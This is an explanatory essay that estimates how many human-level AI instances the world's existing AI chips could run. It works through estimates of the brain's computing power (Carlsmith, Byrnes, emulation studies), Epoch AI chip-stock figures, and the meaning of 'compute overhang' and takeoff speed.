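# Existing AI chips measured in human-brain equivalents, and the compute overhang

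## What do "brain-equivalent" and "compute overhang" mean?

A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, occurs when existing chips have far more capacity than a new AI algorithm needs, so many copies of the resulting system can run as soon as someone discovers the algorithm. One way to measure the overhang is to ask how many human-level AIs existing chips could run if a researcher found an algorithm as efficient as the human brain. A further question is whether the amount of work AI does would then jump within weeks or climb over years.

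Suppose the world has ten million top-grade AI chips, each chip can do 10^15 (a million billion) calculations per second, and a human-level AI needs that same amount of computing power. Each chip could then run one such AI, for a total of ten million. This total depends on the estimate for the brain. If a human-level AI needs a hundred times more computing power, the total falls to a hundred thousand, and if it needs a hundred times less, the total rises to a billion.

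### Counting the copies

Engineers usually measure the speed of AI chips in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A computer stores a floating-point number as significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation, and one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two such numbers. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, consist largely of additions and multiplications. Accelerators are chips that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel, and the best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), so that a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The H100 reaches roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

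The compute stock is the total capacity of all accelerators in existence on a given date, and yearly production is the capacity added to it in a year. After a sudden discovery, only the existing stock would be available at first, because more chips take time to build. Stock and yearly production are unusually close in size at present. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, estimates that installed AI capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace the stock more than triples in a year and about 70 per cent of it is always less than a year old, so any estimate of how many AIs the stock could run goes out of date quickly.

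Making an AI system also takes far more computation than using it. In training, a computer runs the network repeatedly on examples and adjusts its stored numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Running the finished system, called inference, doesn't change the weights. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. After training, anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. Each running copy is called an instance.

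The number of instances that the stock could run at once is

N = u × S / B

where S is the compute stock in FLOP/s, B is the FLOP/s per brain-equivalent (the capacity assumed sufficient to run one AI with human ability at human speed), and u is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Accelerators seldom reach their peak, since their arithmetic units spend part of the time waiting for data. In the example above S is 10^22 FLOP/s and B is 10^15, and the answer of ten million silently set u to 1. With u at 0.3, N falls to three million. N is a count at human speed, and if the algorithm allowed it, the same chips could instead run 300,000 instances at ten times human speed.

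This formula omits much that matters, including skill. B covers the abilities of one person, and Carlsmith explicitly does not require it to be enough for a "superbrain" with the expertise of every human at once. Three million instances would know whatever their training had taught them, and N is the same however much that is. The formula also assumes a finished system and leaves out what it takes to train one.

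Memory is a separate limit. The factor u can account for data that arrives slowly, but an instance that does not fit in a chip's memory cannot run on that chip. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and communication to keep every arithmetic unit busy, and warns that FLOP/s figures alone are therefore not enough to tell which actual computers would match a person.

No single owner holds all of S, either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that the five developers with the most computing power together probably had access to less than half of the world total. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but their frontier AI labs perhaps used only half of that, with the rest going to cloud customers and to uses such as recommender systems. A lab that found a brain-efficient algorithm might therefore start with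 only a fraction of N, and would have to rent, buy or share computing power to get the rest.

### Three meanings of "overhang"

*Hardware overhang*, an entry by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be expensive too, and rare for a time. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) drew the same contrast when reporting on a talk given with Carl Shulman. People who think hardware is holding AI back should expect the first human-level system to need nearly all of the largest computer its makers can afford, with little left over for a second copy. Those who think software is the obstacle should expect hardware to have improved beyond what is needed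 by then, so that many copies, or faster or bigger versions, can follow immediately. The wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate has taken place, emphasizes algorithms. It says the overhang appears when new methods use existing computing power so much better that human-level AI needs only a small fraction of it.

A compute overhang doesn't require idle chips. AI Impacts refers to hardware that its owners can divert to the new system. Second Thoughts reports that demand now saturates all available chips, old and new, and that rents for four-year-old H100s have risen after years of decline. So in 2026, each new instance of the system would displace another paying use.

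Other writers use "compute overhang" to mean the computing capacity left over after training. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) calculated this capacity for Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second with this model. If each instance runs at 40 tokens per second, one chip can run 50 instances and the cluster can run 1.2 million.

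The formula for N gives the same result. A model of this kind does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 40 tokens per second take 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is used as the value of B. At 2,000 tokens per second the chip does 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 28 per cent of its peak, so u is 0.28. For the cluster, S is 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so N is 0.28 × 2.4 × 10^19 / (5.6 × 10^12), or 1.2 million. devrandom assumes that similar ratios will hold for a human-level model. One commenter objected that memory is already a tighter limit than arithmetic and would probably become more so, though another doubted that the problem would grow much with larger models.

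This kind of surplus arises because training takes so much compute, and it doesn't require a breakthrough in efficiency. It can occur with any large model whose makers keep their training cluster. One reader of the AI Impacts blog pointed out that a single training run could therefore take the world from a state in which nobody has a certain capability to one in which anyone with the weights can run many copies.

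Second Thoughts uses "overhang" more loosely, to mean money that firms have not yet spent or factories they have not yet switched to AI chips, rather than capacity in existing chips. Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could easily switch to new designs. AI firms have been drawing on that reserve since, and the essay predicts that it will run low over the next few years.

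The LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed that people stop using the phrase or define it every time, because its author had asked friends what it meant and received different answers. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, a definition the author considers useless. As the comments explain, very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to a given level of algorithmic progress. If forced to choose a definition, the author would say that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which depends more on budgets and chip supply than on how many copies of an AI could run. One commenter defended the older idea, arguing that it makes sense to ask how likely it is that one or a few findable insights would make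 human-level AI possible with much less computation than today's largest training runs use.

Using the brain as the standard partly answers the complaint because it specifies a level of algorithmic progress, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to reach that level. Unless otherwise noted, "compute overhang" below means room to run many copies of an algorithm on existing chips once someone finds it.

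### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Here, a takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject widely known, calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*. A two-year takeoff is therefore slow by the definition used here but moderate by Bostrom's, and people who seem to disagree about speed sometimes expect much the same thing.

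They may also date the start of takeoff differently. Bostrom dates it from when human-level AI exists. A commenter on the *Taboo* post recalls that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a well-known proponent of slow takeoff, dates it earlier, while AI is still below that level. An overhang matters under either definition because it could add millions of AI workers before factories made any more chips.

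### The brain as a yardstick

The brain serves as the measure because it is the only known system with the full range of human abilities. Neuroscientists can examine brains, but nobody can inspect a human-level AI to see how much computation it uses. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same measure to predict when AI would arrive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines with the necessary power in the 2020s. In the appendix to *The Singularity is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected a brain's worth of computing for $1,000 around 2023. Such forecasts also need an argument that the software will follow the hardware. A count of copies doesn't need one, because it is an estimate of how many copies the hardware could run if the software existed.

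A computer can be "equivalent" to a brain in several senses, and each would give a different number. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only bridge anyone has seen is made of steel. Asking how many bricks are equivalent to the steel bridge makes little sense until one says what the answer is for. For the brain, the answer might be the computation needed to do what it does by any method, to do it in a brain-like way, or to do it with a system that real engineers could find through design or training. B is the first of these, applied to cognitive tasks such as writing a program from a description within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Only inputs and outputs count, and whether the machine would be conscious is a separate question.

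In the bridge example, calculating that 100,000 bricks could do the job of the steel shows that 100,000 are enough, but reveals little about how few a cleverer design would need. Likewise, an estimate from the brain gives an amount of compute that should be enough, but the true minimum may be lower, in which case N is too small. The LessWrong wiki describes this as very likely, because natural selection did not favor algorithms that are easy to run on computers. Christiano told Carlsmith that, for at least some tasks, the brain probably uses most of its resources and is close to maximally efficient. If so, an AI that had to match people at everything could not run on much less than B.

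Both views concern possible algorithms, many of which may never be found. Carlsmith also assumes the right software when he judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, though figures a hundred times lower or higher are also plausible.

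## How much computing does a human brain do?

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s falls within a range of estimates from about 10^12 to well above 10^25. Nobody can measure the figure directly, because neurons don't add and multiply numbers the way chips do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four indirect methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the signals that pass between brain cells. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job software can already do, at least roughly, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method works from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method works from the rate at which the brain moves data.

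### Counting spikes

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fiber to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike reaching a synapse usually triggers the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, and if that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron spikes too. The size of the voltage change is the synapse's weight. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. Carlsmith concludes that a model that reproduces those signals would be enough, even without most of the cell's chemistry.

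The cost of the traffic through synapses is a product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

Low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

High end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The synapse count comes from anatomy. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Recordings from living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated from energy use that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8, he found, would take more energy than the whole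 brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. If the true average were 10, the high end of the compute estimate would rise tenfold.

In the simplest model, each spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes 1 FLOP. The upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike allows for complications. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds.

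The synapse count accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, the firing rate for another, and the number of FLOP per spike for the other two. Values near the middle of each range (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike) give about 10^15 FLOP per second.

A brain model must also compute when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update each neuron's voltage hundreds or thousands of times per second, whether or not a spike arrives. The simple on-off rule used in artificial neural networks, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes about 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 10^15 for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley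 model, a set of equations for the flow of ions through a cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain. Carlsmith thinks this last model is more detailed than necessary and uses it for his high-end estimate.

An estimate of the brain's computing should include learning, because people can pick up new skills over weeks or months. An AI that matched them would need continual learning, meaning lasting changes to its stored knowledge while it works. In the classic models of learning, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. More elaborate models give every synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, which might multiply the compute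 by 2 to 30. But many of the biological changes are slow, and new synapses grow rarely compared with how often spikes occur. Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP for learning per spike through a synapse, so learning could take as much compute as everything else that happens at synapses. He calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

Brain cells have other ways to communicate, including chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and direct electrical contacts. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also seem to take part. Carlsmith expects these signals to add little computation, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

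The high-end estimates for synaptic traffic, firing decisions and learning are 10^17 each, which add up to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith considers that total too precise for numbers this rough and keeps 10^13 to 10^17 as the overall range.

This result depends heavily on counting a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With 1,000 steps per second and one FLOP per synapse per step, the synapses alone would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, three or four orders of magnitude more than the same simple model needs if it counts only spikes. Counting only spikes seems fair for an efficient algorithm, since a model with fixed weights has nothing to compute at a synapse that receives no spike, although actual chips may struggle to skip those updates.

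Carlsmith lists nine older estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, that multiply much the same quantities and arrive at 10^12 to 10^17. Their agreement is weak support because they would all be wrong if the basic approach were wrong.

### Three other methods

The functional method can start from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work of detecting edges and motion with 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina also does things Moravec didn't count, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Artificial networks that predict the retina's actual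 output spikes need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 for the brain. The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least ten thousand. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence, since nobody has shown that the networks have to be so large.

Another version uses the visual cortex, the region that handles signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures per second, so a network that kept up with them would use 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith scales this up to a whole brain by guessing how much of the visual cortex the task occupies and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully. His results range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he says he basically made up the largest correction, a factor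 of 1,000.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second. An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers leaves only one 8-bit result, so it erases at least eight bits. An ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore do no more than about 10^21 such operations per second.

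This would be a firm ceiling if the brain worked by ordinary arithmetic, but it may not, and in theory a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits. The better argument is that the brain uses far more energy than the physical limit requires. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase one bit. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very confident the brain would need at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, which would put the requirement below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

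Carlsmith only briefly examined the communication method, which estimates the brain's computing from how much data it moves. Christiano's rough estimate is that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. Nvidia's V100, a chip that does 10^14 FLOP/s, moves more data than that both within the chip and to other chips, so the brain may not compute more than a V100 does. AI Impacts instead compared the brain with supercomputers, using a benchmark for how quickly a machine can search a large network of connections, and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The method's answers therefore differ by a factor of more than 100, and the V100 comparison changes once memory is included.

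Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is required. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and they allow for a nearly 50 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^15. He also warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures because of how he selected the experts.

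Both judgments are about how much would be enough, which can be far more than the minimum. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary of the study, Carlsmith is more convinced by the arguments that less than his range would be enough than by the arguments that more is necessary. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would work.

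### The case for less

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the computing power needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI). His estimate is for a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and it allows for about three years of improvement after the basic method becomes widely known.

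Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate and lowers two of its numbers. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the larger count assigns too many synapses to neurons outside the cortex, and he thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. The result is 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. He is also comfortable with counting one FLOP per spike through a synapse, partly because he finds it plausible that much of what a neuron's branches do amounts to simple logical operations.

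Byrnes's main argument is that a programmer who understands an algorithm can run it with far less computation than someone who simulates the machine it normally runs on. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes thinks that counting FLOP per synapse is like simulating the calculator. An engineer who knew how the brain learns could write the same method directly for silicon, and he guesses that this would cut the computation by a factor of about 100. Applied in full, that factor would lower his estimate to between 10^11 and 10^12, so 10^14 includes a wide margin.

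In 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to get his emulator (a program that makes one computer behave like another) to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Less exact emulators had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. An even more detailed program, which simulates every transistor of early arcade machines, could not run the 1972 game Pong at full speed on the fastest computer of 2011.

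Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with a modern chip, the V100, which has about 20 billion transistors that can each switch a billion times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked and counted one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle would estimate its performance at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The true figure is 10^14 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times lower.

These examples show that a detailed simulation can take far more computing than the job it reproduces. They show less clearly how far below the brain's own requirement a new program could go, since even the rough console emulators needed a PC with about eight times the console's clock speed. Engineers also design digital chips so that the program doesn't depend on the details of each transistor, and evolution had no reason to separate the brain's levels this way. Support for the comparison comes from evidence about the brain itself.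 Neurons are noisy, and many seem to carry the same information. In networks of several thousand neighboring neurons, as few as ten variables may describe most of the joint activity. If so, modeling each neuron separately would be wasteful, and Carlsmith thinks less than 10^13 FLOP/s could plausibly be enough.

Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run such an AI at human speed. He gives an 85 per cent chance that a top gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. In 2024 he said he still held these views but was less sure of some of his reasoning about memory.

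His greatest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. This matters less here than it would for a forecast, because an AI that worked by brute force would not be running a brain-efficient algorithm. We could therefore infer little about B, as defined here, from the amount of computing it used.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, goes much further: he would not be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knows of no written argument for this. An algorithm that takes centuries to find would also have little relevance to today's chips.

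### The case for more

Most of the estimates so far assume that a neuron simply adds up its inputs. Real neurons receive most inputs on dendrites, branching extensions that can produce their own spikes and combine signals before passing them to the cell body. Carlsmith considers this dendritic processing the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing firing decisions require.

In work circulated in 2020 and published in 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex. They fed the neuron model random synaptic inputs and trained the networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. A good match took a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels in each layer. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a small network with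 a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the way these receptors respond to voltage.

Running the larger network takes about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplied this by 100 billion neurons and got 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith doesn't take this as strong evidence. Beniaguev and his colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper limit, because a smaller one might do the same job. Predicting a neuron's exact voltage may also be much harder than reproducing whatever is useful in its behavior. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev's group proposed a direct test: teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success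 would be strong evidence for the high figure, though Christiano was very skeptical that it would work.

The shape of dendrites is another reason to expect a lower compute requirement. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the study and now heads the AI company Anthropic, argued that a branching tree can combine its inputs in only a limited number of places. If each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear step (one whose output isn't proportional to its input) takes ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no active dendrites needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs before passing on a result, the neuron needs 10 × (100 + 10) FLOP for the branches plus 20 for the cell body, or 1,120 in total. Even with as many nonlinear steps as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if a model has to update every branch each millisecond,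 because the branches could then take 100 or 1,000 times more compute than the spikes.

By the limit method, the estimate of 2 × 10^21 is about twice what an ideal 20-watt computer could do with 8-bit numbers. The brain is far from ideal, so neurons are very unlikely to do this much ordinary arithmetic. Chips could still need this much to match the brain if neurons get useful work out of physical processes that take a lot of computing to imitate digitally. In electronics, for example, Sarpeshkar notes that a digital circuit needs about 3,000 transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers, while an analog circuit can multiply two currents with four to eight.

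Estimates based on simulating the brain's biology are higher. In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. Modeling the average activity of groups of neurons would take 10^15 FLOP/s, a network of individual spiking neurons 10^18, a model that includes the cells' metabolism 10^25, and a simulation of the random behavior of single molecules 10^43. Most participants they polled at a workshop on whole brain emulation expected the necessary level to lie between 10^18 and 10^25, but the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

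These figures are for emulating a brain, while B is the computing an AI would need to match what a brain can do. An emulation aims to match a brain's components and internal workings at a chosen level of detail, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing a recent survey of the field. The figure of 10^25 FLOP/s is also more than a thousand times the number of bits the brain could erase per second, so most of it must come from describing chemistry in numbers. It would be the right value of B only if no simpler description of that chemistry preserved human abilities.

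The 2025 survey does little to narrow the range. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, they name the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They also compared twelve landmark simulations and found that these model the wiring between neurons well, but that researchers have done little to test them against behavior. Such tests would show which details an AI could leave out. In 2020, no simulation of the worm *C. elegans* behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and its wiring was mapped in 1986. Computing power did not seem to be the main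 obstacle. Scientists now think emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

Byrnes reports that 108 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the computing needed to run a human-level AI five years after one is first demonstrated. This is over 3,000 times his own upper bound. He suspects that many of them assumed AI would reach human level mostly through larger versions of existing systems, and he notes that the test in the Metaculus question is much easier to pass than his own. The forecasts were also about what engineers will have built, which is only indirect evidence about how much computing an algorithm as efficient as the brain would need.

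### Five values for B

A reasonable central value for a brain-efficient algorithm is 10^15 FLOP/s. The strongest arguments for much higher figures concern the compute needed to imitate neurons in detail, which such an algorithm would by definition avoid unless the detail turned out to be essential. The arguments for lower figures depend on someone understanding the brain's methods well enough to rewrite them for chips, and nobody does yet. The table compares five values, which cover most of the disagreement, with the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, ignoring memory.

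| B (FLOP/s) | H100s per brain-equivalent | What one must believe |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | Synapses number about 10^14, spike once every ten seconds and need one operation per spike, while learning adds almost nothing. Alternatively, a model can treat whole groups of neurons as single units. |
| 10^14 | 0.1 | Simple models of synapses are enough, and engineers can write the brain's learning method directly for chips without simulating neurons. Byrnes considers this a generous upper bound. |
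| 10^15 | 1 | Each spike through a synapse needs about ten operations, including learning, and fairly simple models capture how neurons fire. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this much is enough. |
| 10^17 | 100 | Each spike needs about 100 operations at the highest plausible synapse count and firing rate, or a program must update every synapse each millisecond. The Metaculus median is three times higher. |
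| 10^21 | 1,000,000 | Each neuron does work that only a deep network using about 10^10 FLOP/s can reproduce, and no cheaper method gives the same abilities. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than this. |

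## How many brain-equivalents could today's AI chips run?

If each brain-equivalent needs 10^15 FLOP/s and chips run at 30 per cent of peak speed, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 6 million human-level AIs at once. The chips that will probably have been sold by the end of 2026 could run about 15 million. Analysts know the number of chips to within about a factor of two, but the estimate of compute per brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, so the 15 million could be as low as 150,000 or as high as 1.5 billion.

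### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of estimated AI accelerator sales. It covers the largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Chip companies seldom disclose exact sales figures, so Epoch AI infers most of the numbers from company accounts.

Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 per cent of the total. Every quarter the company reports its revenue from AI computing hardware, and it tells investors roughly how sales divided among its chip models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses these statements to split the revenue by model, then divides each part by an average price estimated from press and analyst reports. For example, Epoch AI attributes about $23 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to the B300, a recent model. At about $43,000 each, that is about 540,000 chips. A B300 is about 2.5 times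 as fast as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100e.

Shipment totals from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Blackwell chips are faster, so the model's total in H100e is about 7 per cent lower than Huang's.

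Estimates for the other companies are less certain. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from statements by Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows how much such estimates can change. In January 2026, new assumptions about Google's purchases and Broadcom's margins raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36 per cent. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed how many it had. But a Trainium2 is only about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so this correction changed the world total by less than 4 per cent.

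Most of the database's 90 per cent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. Epoch AI also looks for the chips by identifying data centers from satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, this search covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The definition of an H100e affects what the total means. Epoch AI now compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives that speed for the H100 as 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2 × 10^15. Chips usually run half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the 10^15 FLOP/s used here. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an earlier count, used 16-bit speed. The change makes little difference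 to the number of H100e, because the ratio between two chips' speeds is usually the same at either precision.

Numerical precision affects S, the compute stock in FLOP/s. Twenty million H100e amount to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 4 × 10^22 with 8-bit. If a brain-efficient algorithm worked well with 8-bit numbers, the same chips could run twice as many instances. This doubling is realistic, since many AI companies already use 8-bit numbers for inference. The counts below, however, assume 16 bits.

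In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI gave a figure of about 20 million for the end of 2025. The Nvidia data behind the January figure stopped in October 2025, so most of the difference comes from sales in the last few months of that year.

Some of these chips were not yet running at the end of 2025, because installation takes a few weeks to several months and Nvidia may record a sale before the data center receives the hardware. About 16 million H100e were running if the delay averages one quarter, or about 12 million if it averages two.

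The total covers only dedicated AI accelerators, so it leaves out gaming cards, phones, ordinary processors and the chips in self-driving cars. Gaming cards are probably the most useful of these for AI. If 500 million are still in use (about five years' output at the rate before ChatGPT) and the typical card is a tenth as fast as an RTX 4090, together they would provide 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That equals 4 million H100e and would raise the end-2025 stock by a fifth.

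Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, and its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. Neither changes the total much, because sales are growing so fast. The chips it recorded for 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e. If all of them had failed, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been 8 per cent smaller.

### Growth and a projection to December 2026

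In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1), which is the seven-month doubling time that Second Thoughts cites. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a newer, lower estimate of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. In 2023 the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

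Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had not appeared in the company's sales figures by the end of July.

Second Thoughts also reports a thousandfold increase in the world's AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022. At 3.3 times a year, capacity would have grown only about 180-fold by the time the essay appeared in spring 2026. The difference probably arises because Epoch AI's running total starts from zero in January 2022. Its first entry is one quarter's sales of Nvidia's A100 chip, equal to about 47,000 H100e, and by spring 2026 the total was probably about 600 times that. The total leaves out the many accelerators companies already owned in January 2022, so the yearly growth rates are a better guide.

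The December 2026 figure is a projection. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e must have been sold that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add about 33 million, for a total of 53 million, rounded to 50 million because the inputs are rough. With a delay of one quarter between sale and installation, about 40 million of these would be running.

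Other evidence points to a similar total. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow two- to threefold in 2026, to between 40 and 60 million. In November, it reported in its *Data Insights* series that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. It also estimated that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 800,000 a year earlier, which is growth of about 2.5 times.

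### The division

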